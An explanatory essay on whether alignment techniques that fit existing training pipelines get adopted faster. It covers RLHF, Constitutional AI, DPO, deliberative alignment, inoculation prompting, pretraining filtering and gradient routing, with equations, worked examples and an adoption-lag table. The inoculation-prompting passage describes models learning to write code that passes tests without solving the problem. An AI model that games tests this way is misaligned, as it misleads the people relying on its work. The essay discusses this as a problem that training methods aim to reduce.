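# Does fit with existing training pipelines predict how fast alignment techniques are adopted?

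## What does it mean for an alignment technique to fit a training pipeline?

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Most recent work on them concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a handful of companies decide which published techniques are used in the most capable ("frontier") models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, is now a standard step at the large developers. Adoption has been slower for other ideas, including gradient routing (training different parts of a model on different kinds of data), interpretable architectures (models built so that people can read their internal computation), formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification)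 and guaranteed-safe designs (systems whose overall safety would depend on such proofs).

One explanation for the difference is convenience. It consists of three claims, any of which could be true while another is false:

1. The techniques that developers adopted quickly slotted into training they already ran.
2. Gradient routing, interpretable architectures, formal verification and guaranteed-safe designs require developers to rebuild that training, or to accept a weaker model.
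3. The short lags on record come from techniques that slotted in, so they understate how long the other agendas will take to pay off.

No published work appears to make all three claims together. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how descriptions of AI in training text affect a model's later behaviour. They advise safety researchers to build for existing pipelines, and they expect developers to adopt a technique more readily when it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. Their advice is roughly the first claim, and they imply the second. They do not measure how long adoption takes. The claim about lags is a statistical inference from the other two, so the hypothesis combines separate observations and each part needs its own evidence.

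### From raw text to a deployed model

A training pipeline is the software, data and sequence of steps a developer uses to turn raw text into a deployed model. Companies disclose little about their pipelines, but Tice and colleagues published the figures for a small one, which can serve as an example.

A training pipeline begins with data filtering. Developers gather text, mostly from the web, and remove duplicates, low-quality text and sometimes material they don't want the model trained on. For one of their models, Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

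Pretraining comes next. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, which engineers call weights or parameters (6.9 billion of them here, far fewer than in a frontier model). Given a stretch of text, the function assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly it did: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the training software steps the opposite way. In symbols, with weights θ, loss L and step size η, each update is

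θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The software repeats this over the whole corpus, which here is 500 billion tokens. One such run and the next stage together took about 20,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips.

Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the training data. Tice and colleagues trained on 50 billion more tokens of better text and longer documents, reset the step size, and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a separate stage. The result is still a base model, which continues text fluently but was never taught to act as an assistant.

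Post-training does that teaching, usually in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of loss to example conversations, 2.15 million of them in this pipeline. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Tice and colleagues trained the model directly on 270,000 such pairs, while the older method, RLHF, uses the pairs to train a second model that gives any answer a single score, the reward. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check (such as running tests on code) scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

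Tice and colleagues stopped before reinforcement learning, but frontier developers continue through it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the training sequence from InstructGPT to Olmo 3. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 from March 2022, had three post-training steps. Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, runs through every stage described above. Several 2026 recipes also train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

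Developers add more safety measures around the model once its weights are final. Stamos's Stanford lecture in *AI Safety Part I* divides the safety process into five steps: written principles, safety training, adversarial testing, safeguards at deployment and live monitoring. The safeguards are often classifiers, smaller models that screen users' inputs and the main model's outputs. Developers can add or replace a classifier without changing the main model's weights.

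### Insertion points and the fit checklist

Every technique has an insertion point in this process, defined by the stage at which it enters and the component it changes there. That component is the data, the loss or reward, the update rule (how a gradient turns into new weights), or the architecture (the structure of the function being trained). Together, the four components and the two main halves of training form a grid.

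| Component changed | Pretraining and midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering out text about AI, or adding text about well-behaved AI | Rewording the prompts in the training examples |
| Loss or reward | A safety objective alongside next-token prediction | A penalty on drifting away from earlier, aligned behaviour |
| Update rule | Gradient routing | Freezing chosen weights during fine-tuning |
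| Architecture | A built-in "concept module" | An adapter, a small set of new weights added to a finished base model |

The reworded prompts are the method of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. When coding examples contain solutions that cheat the tests, they add an instruction to the prompt asking for such solutions, and the model then learns less of a general habit of cheating. The drift penalty comes from *Selective Generalization*, whose experiments added a term to the fine-tuning loss that grows as the model's output probabilities on alignment data move away from their earlier values. The concept module is part of an experimental model from the company Guide Labs. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* describes the model as an attempt to build interpretability into the architecture, with the module in place from pretraining onward. Classifiers and monitors are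 not in the grid because they don't change any part of training.

The less a developer must change an existing pipeline to use a technique, the better the technique fits. The grid gives a first guess at fit. Changing post-training data is usually easy, but changing the architecture before pretraining usually isn't. Four questions make the guess more precise.

1. Does the technique need a new pretraining run?
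2. Does it need new labels, meaning judgements from people or models that the developer does not already collect?
3. Does it need new infrastructure, such as different training code or a different workforce?
4. Does it force changes to later stages?

The answers do not add up to a score, because a yes to the question about pretraining can outweigh the other three. For inoculation prompting, all four answers are close to no. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. It proposes building alignment into a model's development from the start instead of adding it once the core capabilities are in place. A developer who fully adopted this proposal would probably answer yes to all four questions.

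RLHF fits the training pipelines of 2026 perfectly, but only because developers built them around it. In 2022 it required new labels and new infrastructure, so OpenAI had to write an RLHF codebase and hire and manage human labellers. If we judge fit against today's pipeline, every adopted technique will fit, because adoption changed the pipeline, and the hypothesis becomes true by definition. To test the hypothesis, we have to judge a technique's fit against the pipeline as it stood when the technique was published.

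Fit also depends more on the version of a technique than on the idea behind it. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well, then compared three ways of adding them: throughout pretraining and midtraining, during midtraining only, or in a short extra run covering the final 1% of base-model training. After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of test scenarios. The model trained on them only in the final 1% chose it in 15.2%, after seeing about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit without a new pretraining run. The scenarios were two-option questions put to small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to frontier systems. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) looks at training a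 larger standard model to imitate one whose safety came from pretraining. If that worked at scale, developers could bring the effects of a pretraining technique into a model during post-training, when several of them already use this kind of imitation (distillation) for other purposes.

How well a change to pretraining fits also depends on when it is proposed. A data filter fits very poorly with a model that already exists, since using it means starting training again. For a model whose pretraining begins next quarter, it adds one step to the data preparation that has to happen anyway. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists data filtering among the common ways to limit dangerous capabilities, together with unlearning (removing specific knowledge after training) and distillation. For changes to pretraining data, poor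 fit may therefore mean little more than waiting for the next run. New architectures and new update rules are harder to introduce, because the code that spreads training over thousands of chips is written for the old ones.

### The alignment tax

The disadvantages of using a safer method are usually called the alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models." They tested this with a prompt, which is about the lightest intervention available because it changes no weights. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations, some 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, small models did markedly worse with the prompt than without it, apparently because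 it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. On a word-prediction test called Lambada, the prompt made models of every size do slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

Later usage is broader. The reference entry *Alignment Tax* on the discussion forum LessWrong counts developer time and extra compute as well as lost performance. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the tax into three types around the end of 2022 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

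If an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores less, the difference is the performance tax. Leike preferred to express this tax as compute. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to get back to Z, the tax is T%. Always drawing two answers and keeping the better one doubles the computation, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example was drawing four answers on a tenth of all tasks, which he calculated as a 40% tax. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post about the piece, pointed out that the tax is 30%, because the other nine tenths need no extra computation. The first version of InstructGPT had a performance tax on question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning.

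A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, such as researchers' time, compute, and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He added that most of this tax does not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. In practice, though, he thought larger models probably get more alignment work, because their higher development cost justifies a bigger team.

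A time-to-deployment tax is the "wall-clock time taken to produce a sufficiently aligned model from a pretrained model." For GPT-3, it was about nine months. OpenAI could later get a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the code and data.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division, into performance, cost and date. For example, it rates training state-of-the-art systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but weak on date, because it would be hard to get right and therefore slow.

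Leike cared about all three taxes because they "hinder adoption", so his terms are close to those of the hypothesis. Capability cost, the performance lost or the extra compute needed for equal performance, corresponds to his performance tax. Fit has no exact counterpart. It describes what has to change in the pipeline, while the development and time-to-deployment taxes cover much of the work and time the change takes. These taxes can fall even when the technique stays the same. With InstructGPT, getting from a pretrained model to an aligned one took two thirds less time once the code and data existed.

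Tice and colleagues combine implementation complexity and lost capability in a single "safety tax". That makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a technique, but it doesn't help show which of the two drives adoption. There is some reason to doubt that lost capability alone does. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the usefulness lost to a safety measure as one important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not most of the explanation.

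### Where fit and capability cost come apart

Techniques that fit a training pipeline well do not always reduce capability less than techniques that fit badly. If they did, nobody could tell whether fit or capability loss explained how fast techniques are adopted.

A technique can fit a pipeline very well and still make the model less capable. Developers often train a model to reason at length before answering, which can damage its safety. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a harmfulness score rose from 16.70 to 60.40 after reasoning training. The natural repair is ordinary safety fine-tuning afterwards, which uses an existing dataset and existing code and gets four noes on the checklist. It made the model safer again but significantly lowered its reasoning scores on three benchmarks. The loss varied widely. For one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was only 1.01% with a dataset called SafeChain,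 possibly because another DeepSeek model had generated that dataset and its style was already familiar.

Tice and colleagues trained a model on text with the AI discussion filtered out. Because the filter applied to pretraining, they needed a new run from the beginning, which makes the technique about the worst possible fit for a developer with a finished model. Adding good-behaviour documents in the last 1% of training fits far better. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven capability benchmarks, the unfiltered model 0.49, and the model trained with the added documents 0.47. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise, but these results don't suggest that the technique that was harder to insert reduced capability more.

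Filtering at the same insertion point can reduce a model's capabilities slightly or severely, depending on what it removes. A general model can easily do without text about AI. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as a harder case, since the skill that makes a model valuable to programmers also helps attackers, and a developer who filtered it out would lose part of the product.

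The distinction matters because the claim about the slower agendas is that they require either a rebuilt pipeline or a weaker model. Better tooling might help interpretable architectures a great deal if they perform as well as existing models and are delayed only because nobody wants to rewrite the training code. It will not help much if they are delayed because they perform worse. RLHF alone cannot show which obstacle matters more, because *The case for a negative alignment tax* attributes its spread to improvements in task performance and natural conversation, so developers had a commercial reason to accept the labellers and the new code.

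### Adoption lag and time to payoff

Two durations run through the argument, and they are easy to confuse. Adoption lag is the time from a technique's first public description to its first documented use in a deployed frontier model. Time to payoff starts earlier, when somebody begins work on the research agenda, and ends at the agenda's first effect on deployed systems. If that effect arrives with the first adopted technique, then

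time to payoff = research time before the first public description + adoption lag

A technique can therefore have a short adoption lag even if the research leading to it took a very long time. Somebody choosing what to research cares about the research time and the adoption lag combined, but the published record mostly covers the lag.

Both durations differ from Leike's time-to-deployment tax, which a developer incurs again for every model. They also differ from the lag in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, which is the time between the arrival of a new capability and the safety result that addresses it.

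Measuring adoption by documented use introduces errors of its own. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, for evidence of how their developers align them. He found recent documents less than transparent, with relevant details sometimes deep in the appendices of hundred-page reports. A company may use a technique for a year before disclosing it, which makes the measured lag too long, or may never disclose it, which leaves no lag to measure. The measured lag can also be too short. If a company invents a technique, uses it privately and publishes it at launch, the lag is close to zero even though the work may have taken years.

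If a technique was first described thirty months ago and no developer has adopted it, its adoption lag is at least thirty months. Statisticians call this a censored case because only a lower bound on the duration is known. A table of adopted techniques leaves out all such cases, so an average taken from it understates the typical wait.

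## Where in the pipeline did the quickly adopted techniques go?

Frontier model developers have adopted at least six published alignment techniques: RLHF, Constitutional AI, direct preference optimization (DPO), deliberative alignment, inoculation prompting and safety filtering of pretraining data. Filtering changes the pretraining data, and the other five work in post-training. RLHF took about five years to go from its first well-known paper to a product, far longer than any of the others. It also created most of the stage that the later post-training techniques modify, so their quick adoption depended on the years of earlier work on RLHF.

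### RLHF and the stage it built

When a system learns a video game by reinforcement, the on-screen score can serve as its reward, but nobody can write a scoring rule for a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead fitted a scoring rule to people's choices in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

Three processes ran side by side in their system. An agent played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. The software took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person picked the better clip of each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks. If the reward model assigns total rewards r₁ and r₂ to two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

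P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings rest on a similar idea. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, which turns out to be the key to DPO.

The method fitted well into reinforcement learning researchers' existing pipelines in 2017, because they could keep the agent, the game and the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used two existing algorithms, almost entirely with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks, so the main change was the source of the reward. The experiments with real feedback took only between half an hour and five hours of people's time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

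Language models, by contrast, had no reinforcement learning stage in which to swap the reward, because developers trained them to predict text. OpenAI had to add that stage, and began with narrow tasks. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, from 2020, describes the sequence: train an initial summarisation model, collect human comparisons of summaries, train a reward model on the comparisons, then fine-tune the summarisation model to get a high reward.

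Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same sequence to the much wider range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. This is the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers for a set of 33,000. A further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, supplied the exercises for reinforcement learning. In that last step an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model to maximise

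E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score, averaged over many answers. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores reliably.

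The RLHF training steps all came after pretraining and did not change it. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Fine-tuning it on the example answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60, so together they used under 2% of the original compute. OpenAI could start from the GPT-3 it already had, so RLHF was a poor fit with the existing pipeline only in a limited way.

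By the end of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had a labelling workforce, a set of comparisons, a reward model and a working reinforcement learning loop that it could use again. It trained ChatGPT by the same method, with small changes to data collection (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote both sides of conversations, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. A developer that already has these components can change one part of the training stage without changing the rest.

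### When RLHF reached a deployed model

RLHF's first deployment is usually dated to 27 January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were the default in its API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The announcement presents RLHF as the core technique. Earlier InstructGPT models had been available in the API since January 2021, but Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI trained those only on demonstrations.

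According to a footnote to the announcement, the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the ones in the paper but a "slightly different training method", which makes the date less certain. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, drew attention to the footnote after its author had spent months attributing one model's odd behaviour to RLHF. OpenAI then published an index of its models, which showed that it had trained text-davinci-002, a later InstructGPT model, with a procedure called FeedME that uses no reinforcement learning. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, as a true RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI supplied the human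 feedback, so it isn't an independent source, but its description matches OpenAI's index.

The lag from June 2017 is 55 months to the January announcement and 65 months to text-davinci-003. The second figure fits the definition better because text-davinci-003 used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as the 2017 paper described.

FeedME turned human ratings into a better model using only the fine-tuning code that every developer already had, and it was in the product about ten months before the version with reinforcement learning. The fit hypothesis predicts this order, although the two methods were not fully independent. Jan Leike told a reader that FeedME's highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and some of those may have been RLHF models.

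### Constitutional AI changed the source of the labels

RLHF needs people to judge each new kind of behaviour that a developer wants to encourage or prevent. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a model make the judgements about harm instead, guided by a short list of written principles called the constitution.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the method's two phases in its notes on Anthropic. In the supervised phase, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning phase, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better satisfies a principle, such as encouraging freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. These picks replace the human comparisons used in RLHF, and the remaining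 steps are the same. Anthropic fits a reward model, then trains against it.

The replacement was partial, since people still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. On the fit checklist, Constitutional AI needs no new pretraining run and little new infrastructure. It needs new labels, but a model writes them, which *Constitutional AI* gives as one reason for developing the method. A developer that changes what it wants from the model can revise the principles and generate new labels without commissioning another round of human labeling.

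The constitutional AI paper appeared in December 2022. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced Claude's general release on 14 March 2023 and credited the company's research into helpful, honest and harmless systems. Inquirer Technology's report *Anthropic AI Launched ChatGPT Rival Claude* named constitutional AI as the technique. Anthropic published Claude's constitution, with 58 principles, in May 2023. The lag between the paper and documented use is therefore three months if the press report counts as documentation and five if only the constitution does. Better evidence is hard to find, and Chalkidis treated Anthropic's 2022 research papers as the documentation for the first Claude because he found nothing else.

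The delay may have been even shorter than three months. Companies including Notion and Quora had been testing Claude in a closed trial for some months before March, so outside use may have begun at about the time the paper came out. Anthropic had invented the method, which could explain the speed just as well as fit with the existing pipeline does.

### DPO removed the reward model and kept the pairs

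By 2023 the awkward part of RLHF was reinforcement learning, which required software to generate new answers throughout training, score them with a second model and control a sometimes unstable process. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers could aim for the same objective by training directly on the preference pairs.

Their argument starts from the objective for InstructGPT's last step, reward minus a penalty for drift. For any reward function r, mathematicians already knew the exact form of the model that maximises it:

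π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

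In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Write y_w for the answer the labeller preferred and y_l for the one the labeller rejected. The DPO loss on a pair is

L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

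and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The language model's own probabilities now do the reward model's job.

A toy model shows what one update does. Suppose the model can give only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and a labeller preferred A. The reference model gives A a probability of 40% and B 60%, and training starts from the same values. Let β = 0.5. Both ratios in the loss equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The model has one adjustable number, θ, the log-odds of A, which starts at log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. At this point the gradient is −β × σ(0) = −0.25. With a step size of 2, the update raises θ by 0.5, to 0.095. The model now gives A 52.4% and B 47.6%, and the loss is

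−log σ( 0.5 × [log(0.524/0.4) − log(0.476/0.6)] ) = −log σ(0.25) = 0.576

The next gradient is a little weaker, at −0.22, because the model has moved some way in the right direction. Pairs it still gets wrong therefore have more influence on training than pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the supervised fine-tuning before them and the frozen reference model. It removes the separate reward model, the generation of new answers during training, and PPO. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue. A team that already had comparisons from RLHF could try it without collecting new data, and Rafailov and colleagues expected people to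 reuse public preference datasets in this way.

DPO came out in May 2023. The earliest deployment in Chalkidis's survey is the instruction-following version of Mixtral. Its developer, Mistral, reported using DPO in a January 2024 paper, which gives a lag of eight months, but Mixtral was a strong open model more than a frontier one. Meta's Llama 3 from July 2024 fits the definition better, since its largest version competed with the leading closed models, and it gives a lag of 14 months.

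Meta replaced PPO with DPO and left the adjacent steps of its pipeline in place. In the history of training recipes by Lambert and Timbers, Llama 2, from July 2023, went through repeated rounds of rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest) followed by PPO. Llama 3 went through six rounds, each with a reward model, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO had made the reward model unnecessary for the preference step, but Meta kept one to choose training examples. DPO's inventors had not emphasised using it this way. However, the evidence comes mostly from companies that publish their weights. Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as many stages of RLHF.

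### Deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting changed the training text

OpenAI's reasoning models, which began with o1 in 2024, write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ordinary safety training for such a model would require people to write thousands of careful chains of thought. In deliberative alignment, a model writes them instead. OpenAI gives the model a request and the relevant safety rules, and the model reasons about how the rules apply before it answers. OpenAI discards the poor attempts, deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grading model that is given the rules scores the answers.

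Deliberative alignment changes the fine-tuning examples and the source of the reward, but not pretraining or the fine-tuning loss. Chalkidis groups it with Constitutional AI because in both, a model produces the curated answers or judgements that people used to provide. But a developer needs a reasoning model before it can use deliberative alignment, so nobody could have adopted it much earlier.

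The Future of Life Institute lists o1, o3 and o4-mini as models that OpenAI taught to reason over its Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI published the method in December 2024, about three months after it released o1 in preview, so the adoption lag is zero or slightly negative.

Inoculation prompting makes the smallest change of the six. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is −log π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the answer the model should learn. The technique changes only x, and keeps the same y, loss function and update rule. Suppose y is code that passes its tests without solving the problem, and the model has a 2% probability of producing it from the plain prompt. The loss is 3.9, and reducing it makes the model more likely to cheat on similar requests. If the developer adds an instruction asking for code that only has to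 pass the tests, and the probability with that instruction is 60%, the loss is 0.5, so training changes the model much less. The developer leaves the instruction out after training.

The percentages are invented, but the explanation agrees with an experiment by Wichers and colleagues. They found that the instructions that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before fine-tuning also best prevented the model from learning it.

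The inoculation prompting paper dates from October 2025. Anthropic seems to have been using the technique to train Claude by that November, which would make the lag about a month, although the starting date is uncertain.

### Filtering went into pretraining

Unlike the techniques discussed so far, safety filtering requires developers to retrain a model from scratch, but they adopted it anyway. A safety filter is one more classifier in the data cleaning they already did, and it doesn't change the architecture, loss or training code.

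Ouyang and colleagues describe an early version from August 2021, in which Ngo and others wrote trigger phrases typical of harmful text. They used a language model to estimate how likely each document was to lead into one of those phrases, and removed the documents with a high likelihood. A model trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful material but was slightly worse at predicting text in general.

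In January 2022 OpenAI mentioned pretraining filters among the ideas it was exploring. It used one for GPT-4, released in March 2023, combining classifiers with word lists to reduce erotic text in the training data. The lag was about 19 months. Filtering has since expanded from offensive text to dangerous knowledge. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier developers increasingly filter pretraining data, and cites documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

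Adding a filter is easier than making an accurate one. A pretraining corpus is so large that developers rely on keyword lists, rules of thumb and small classifiers, which miss harmful text that takes some context to recognise. They also remove harmless text. Shilov and colleagues give the example of a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was actually hazardous. Using it meant deleting over 8% of the training data. (They raise the problem because their own method, a form of gradient routing, copes better with mislabelled documents.)

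Building the classifier also takes some new labels. Even so, the adoption of filtering suggests that a technique fits well only if the developer already does something similar at that point in the pipeline, and that this point doesn't have to come after pretraining.

### The lags side by side

| Technique | Insertion point | Part replaced or added | First description | First documented deployment | Lag |
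|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Post-training: reward | Adds comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning | June 2017 | November 2022, text-davinci-003 (January 2022 if the first default InstructGPT counts) | 65 months (or 55) |
| Pretraining data filtering | Pretraining: data | Adds a safety classifier to existing filters | August 2021 (earlier chatbot work exists) | March 2023, GPT-4 | About 19 months |
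| Constitutional AI | Post-training: data | Replaces human labels for harm with a model's labels | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude (press report), or May 2023 (published constitution) | 3 to 5 months |
| DPO | Post-training: loss | Replaces PPO, and optionally the reward model | May 2023 | July 2024, Llama 3 (January 2024 if Mixtral counts) | 14 months (or 8) |
| Deliberative alignment | Post-training: data and reward | Replaces human-written answers with a model's reasoning about written rules | December 2024 | 2024, o1 | About zero |
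| Inoculation prompting | Post-training: data | Replaces the wording of training prompts | October 2025 | November 2025, Claude (uncertain) | About 1 month |

RLHF's lag depends heavily on the start date. Christiano and colleagues cite studies of learning from human ratings and rankings that go back to 2011, and present their contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks. Counting from 2011 would put the lag at over a decade. A later start is also reasonable, because in June 2017 no company was selling a general-purpose language model, so RLHF had no pipeline to join. OpenAI opened its API with GPT-3 in June 2020. Counting from then, the lag is 19 months to the January 2022 announcement and 29 months to text-davinci-003.

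Even on these shorter counts, RLHF was slower than every later post-training technique, whose lags run from about zero to 14 months. Those techniques all relied on preference pairs or on the routine of fine-tuning a finished model on curated examples, which OpenAI had needed time to build. This supports the idea that fast techniques went into existing places in the pipeline. It is weaker evidence of how fast a well-fitting technique is likely to be adopted, because the table leaves out the many proposals for changing a loss or a prompt that would fit just as well but have never appeared in a developer's documentation.

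The 19 months for filtering include time when it was too late to change GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, seven months before its release, and OpenAI had settled on the training data even earlier. So OpenAI must have decided to filter within about a year of the 2021 paper.

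## What would a developer have to change to use gradient routing?

Gradient routing keeps dangerous documents in the training data, where a safety filter would remove them, but limits which of the model's weights can learn from them. The developer can then delete those weights after training. A single training run therefore yields two models, one with the dangerous knowledge for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, October 2024) described the method.

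Researchers have since published several other versions. Some also work during pretraining, while the newest, from October 2026, works during reinforcement learning and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The versions require such different changes that "rebuilding the pipeline" could accurately describe one but not another.

### One training step, with and without routing

Training software calculates gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss, which engineers call backpropagation. Take any unit v in the network and the units u that use its output. The gradient at v is a sum over those units, and Cloud and colleagues multiply each term by an extra factor α:

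gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses the factors separately for each kind of data. When they all equal 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. A factor of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. The factors don't change the model's prediction, because they apply only during the backward pass. The sample implementation takes a few lines in PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks.

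A network with two weights shows the effect (the numbers are invented). The weight r holds knowledge the developer wants to retain, and f holds knowledge the developer may want the model to forget. For an input x, the network predicts ŷ = (r + f)x, and its loss is ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the right answer. Both weights therefore have the same gradient, (ŷ − y)x. Suppose that r = 0.2, f = 0.1, the step size is 0.5, and the network trains on a biology document with x = 1 and y = 1. The prediction is 0.3 and each gradient is −0.7, so an ordinary update raises both weights by 0.35. With routing, the software sets the gradient of r to zero, so the update changes only f.

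| Update on the biology document | r | f | Prediction | Prediction after deleting f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Routed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Routed, with the gradient of f doubled | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Deleting f after the routed update removes everything the network learned from the document, while deleting it after the ordinary update leaves more than half of the right answer in r. The network learns only half as much from the routed update, but a developer can correct this by doubling the gradient of f.

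Suppose the next document is identical, but the classifier fails to label it as biology. The software treats it as ordinary text and updates both weights. Because f already supplies part of the answer, the prediction is 0.65 and the error is only 0.35, so r rises from 0.20 to 0.375. A model trained on filtered data has no f, so with r at the same 0.20, its error is 0.80 and r rises to 0.60. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once some weights specialise in a subject, they also take up much of what the model learns from unlabelled documents about it. Cloud and colleagues give this as the reason a developer who has labels might use gradient routing instead of filtering.

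### Removing a subject during pretraining

The first tests were small. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the training data. They added neurons, routed the gradients from selected words in those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data was the hardest method to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

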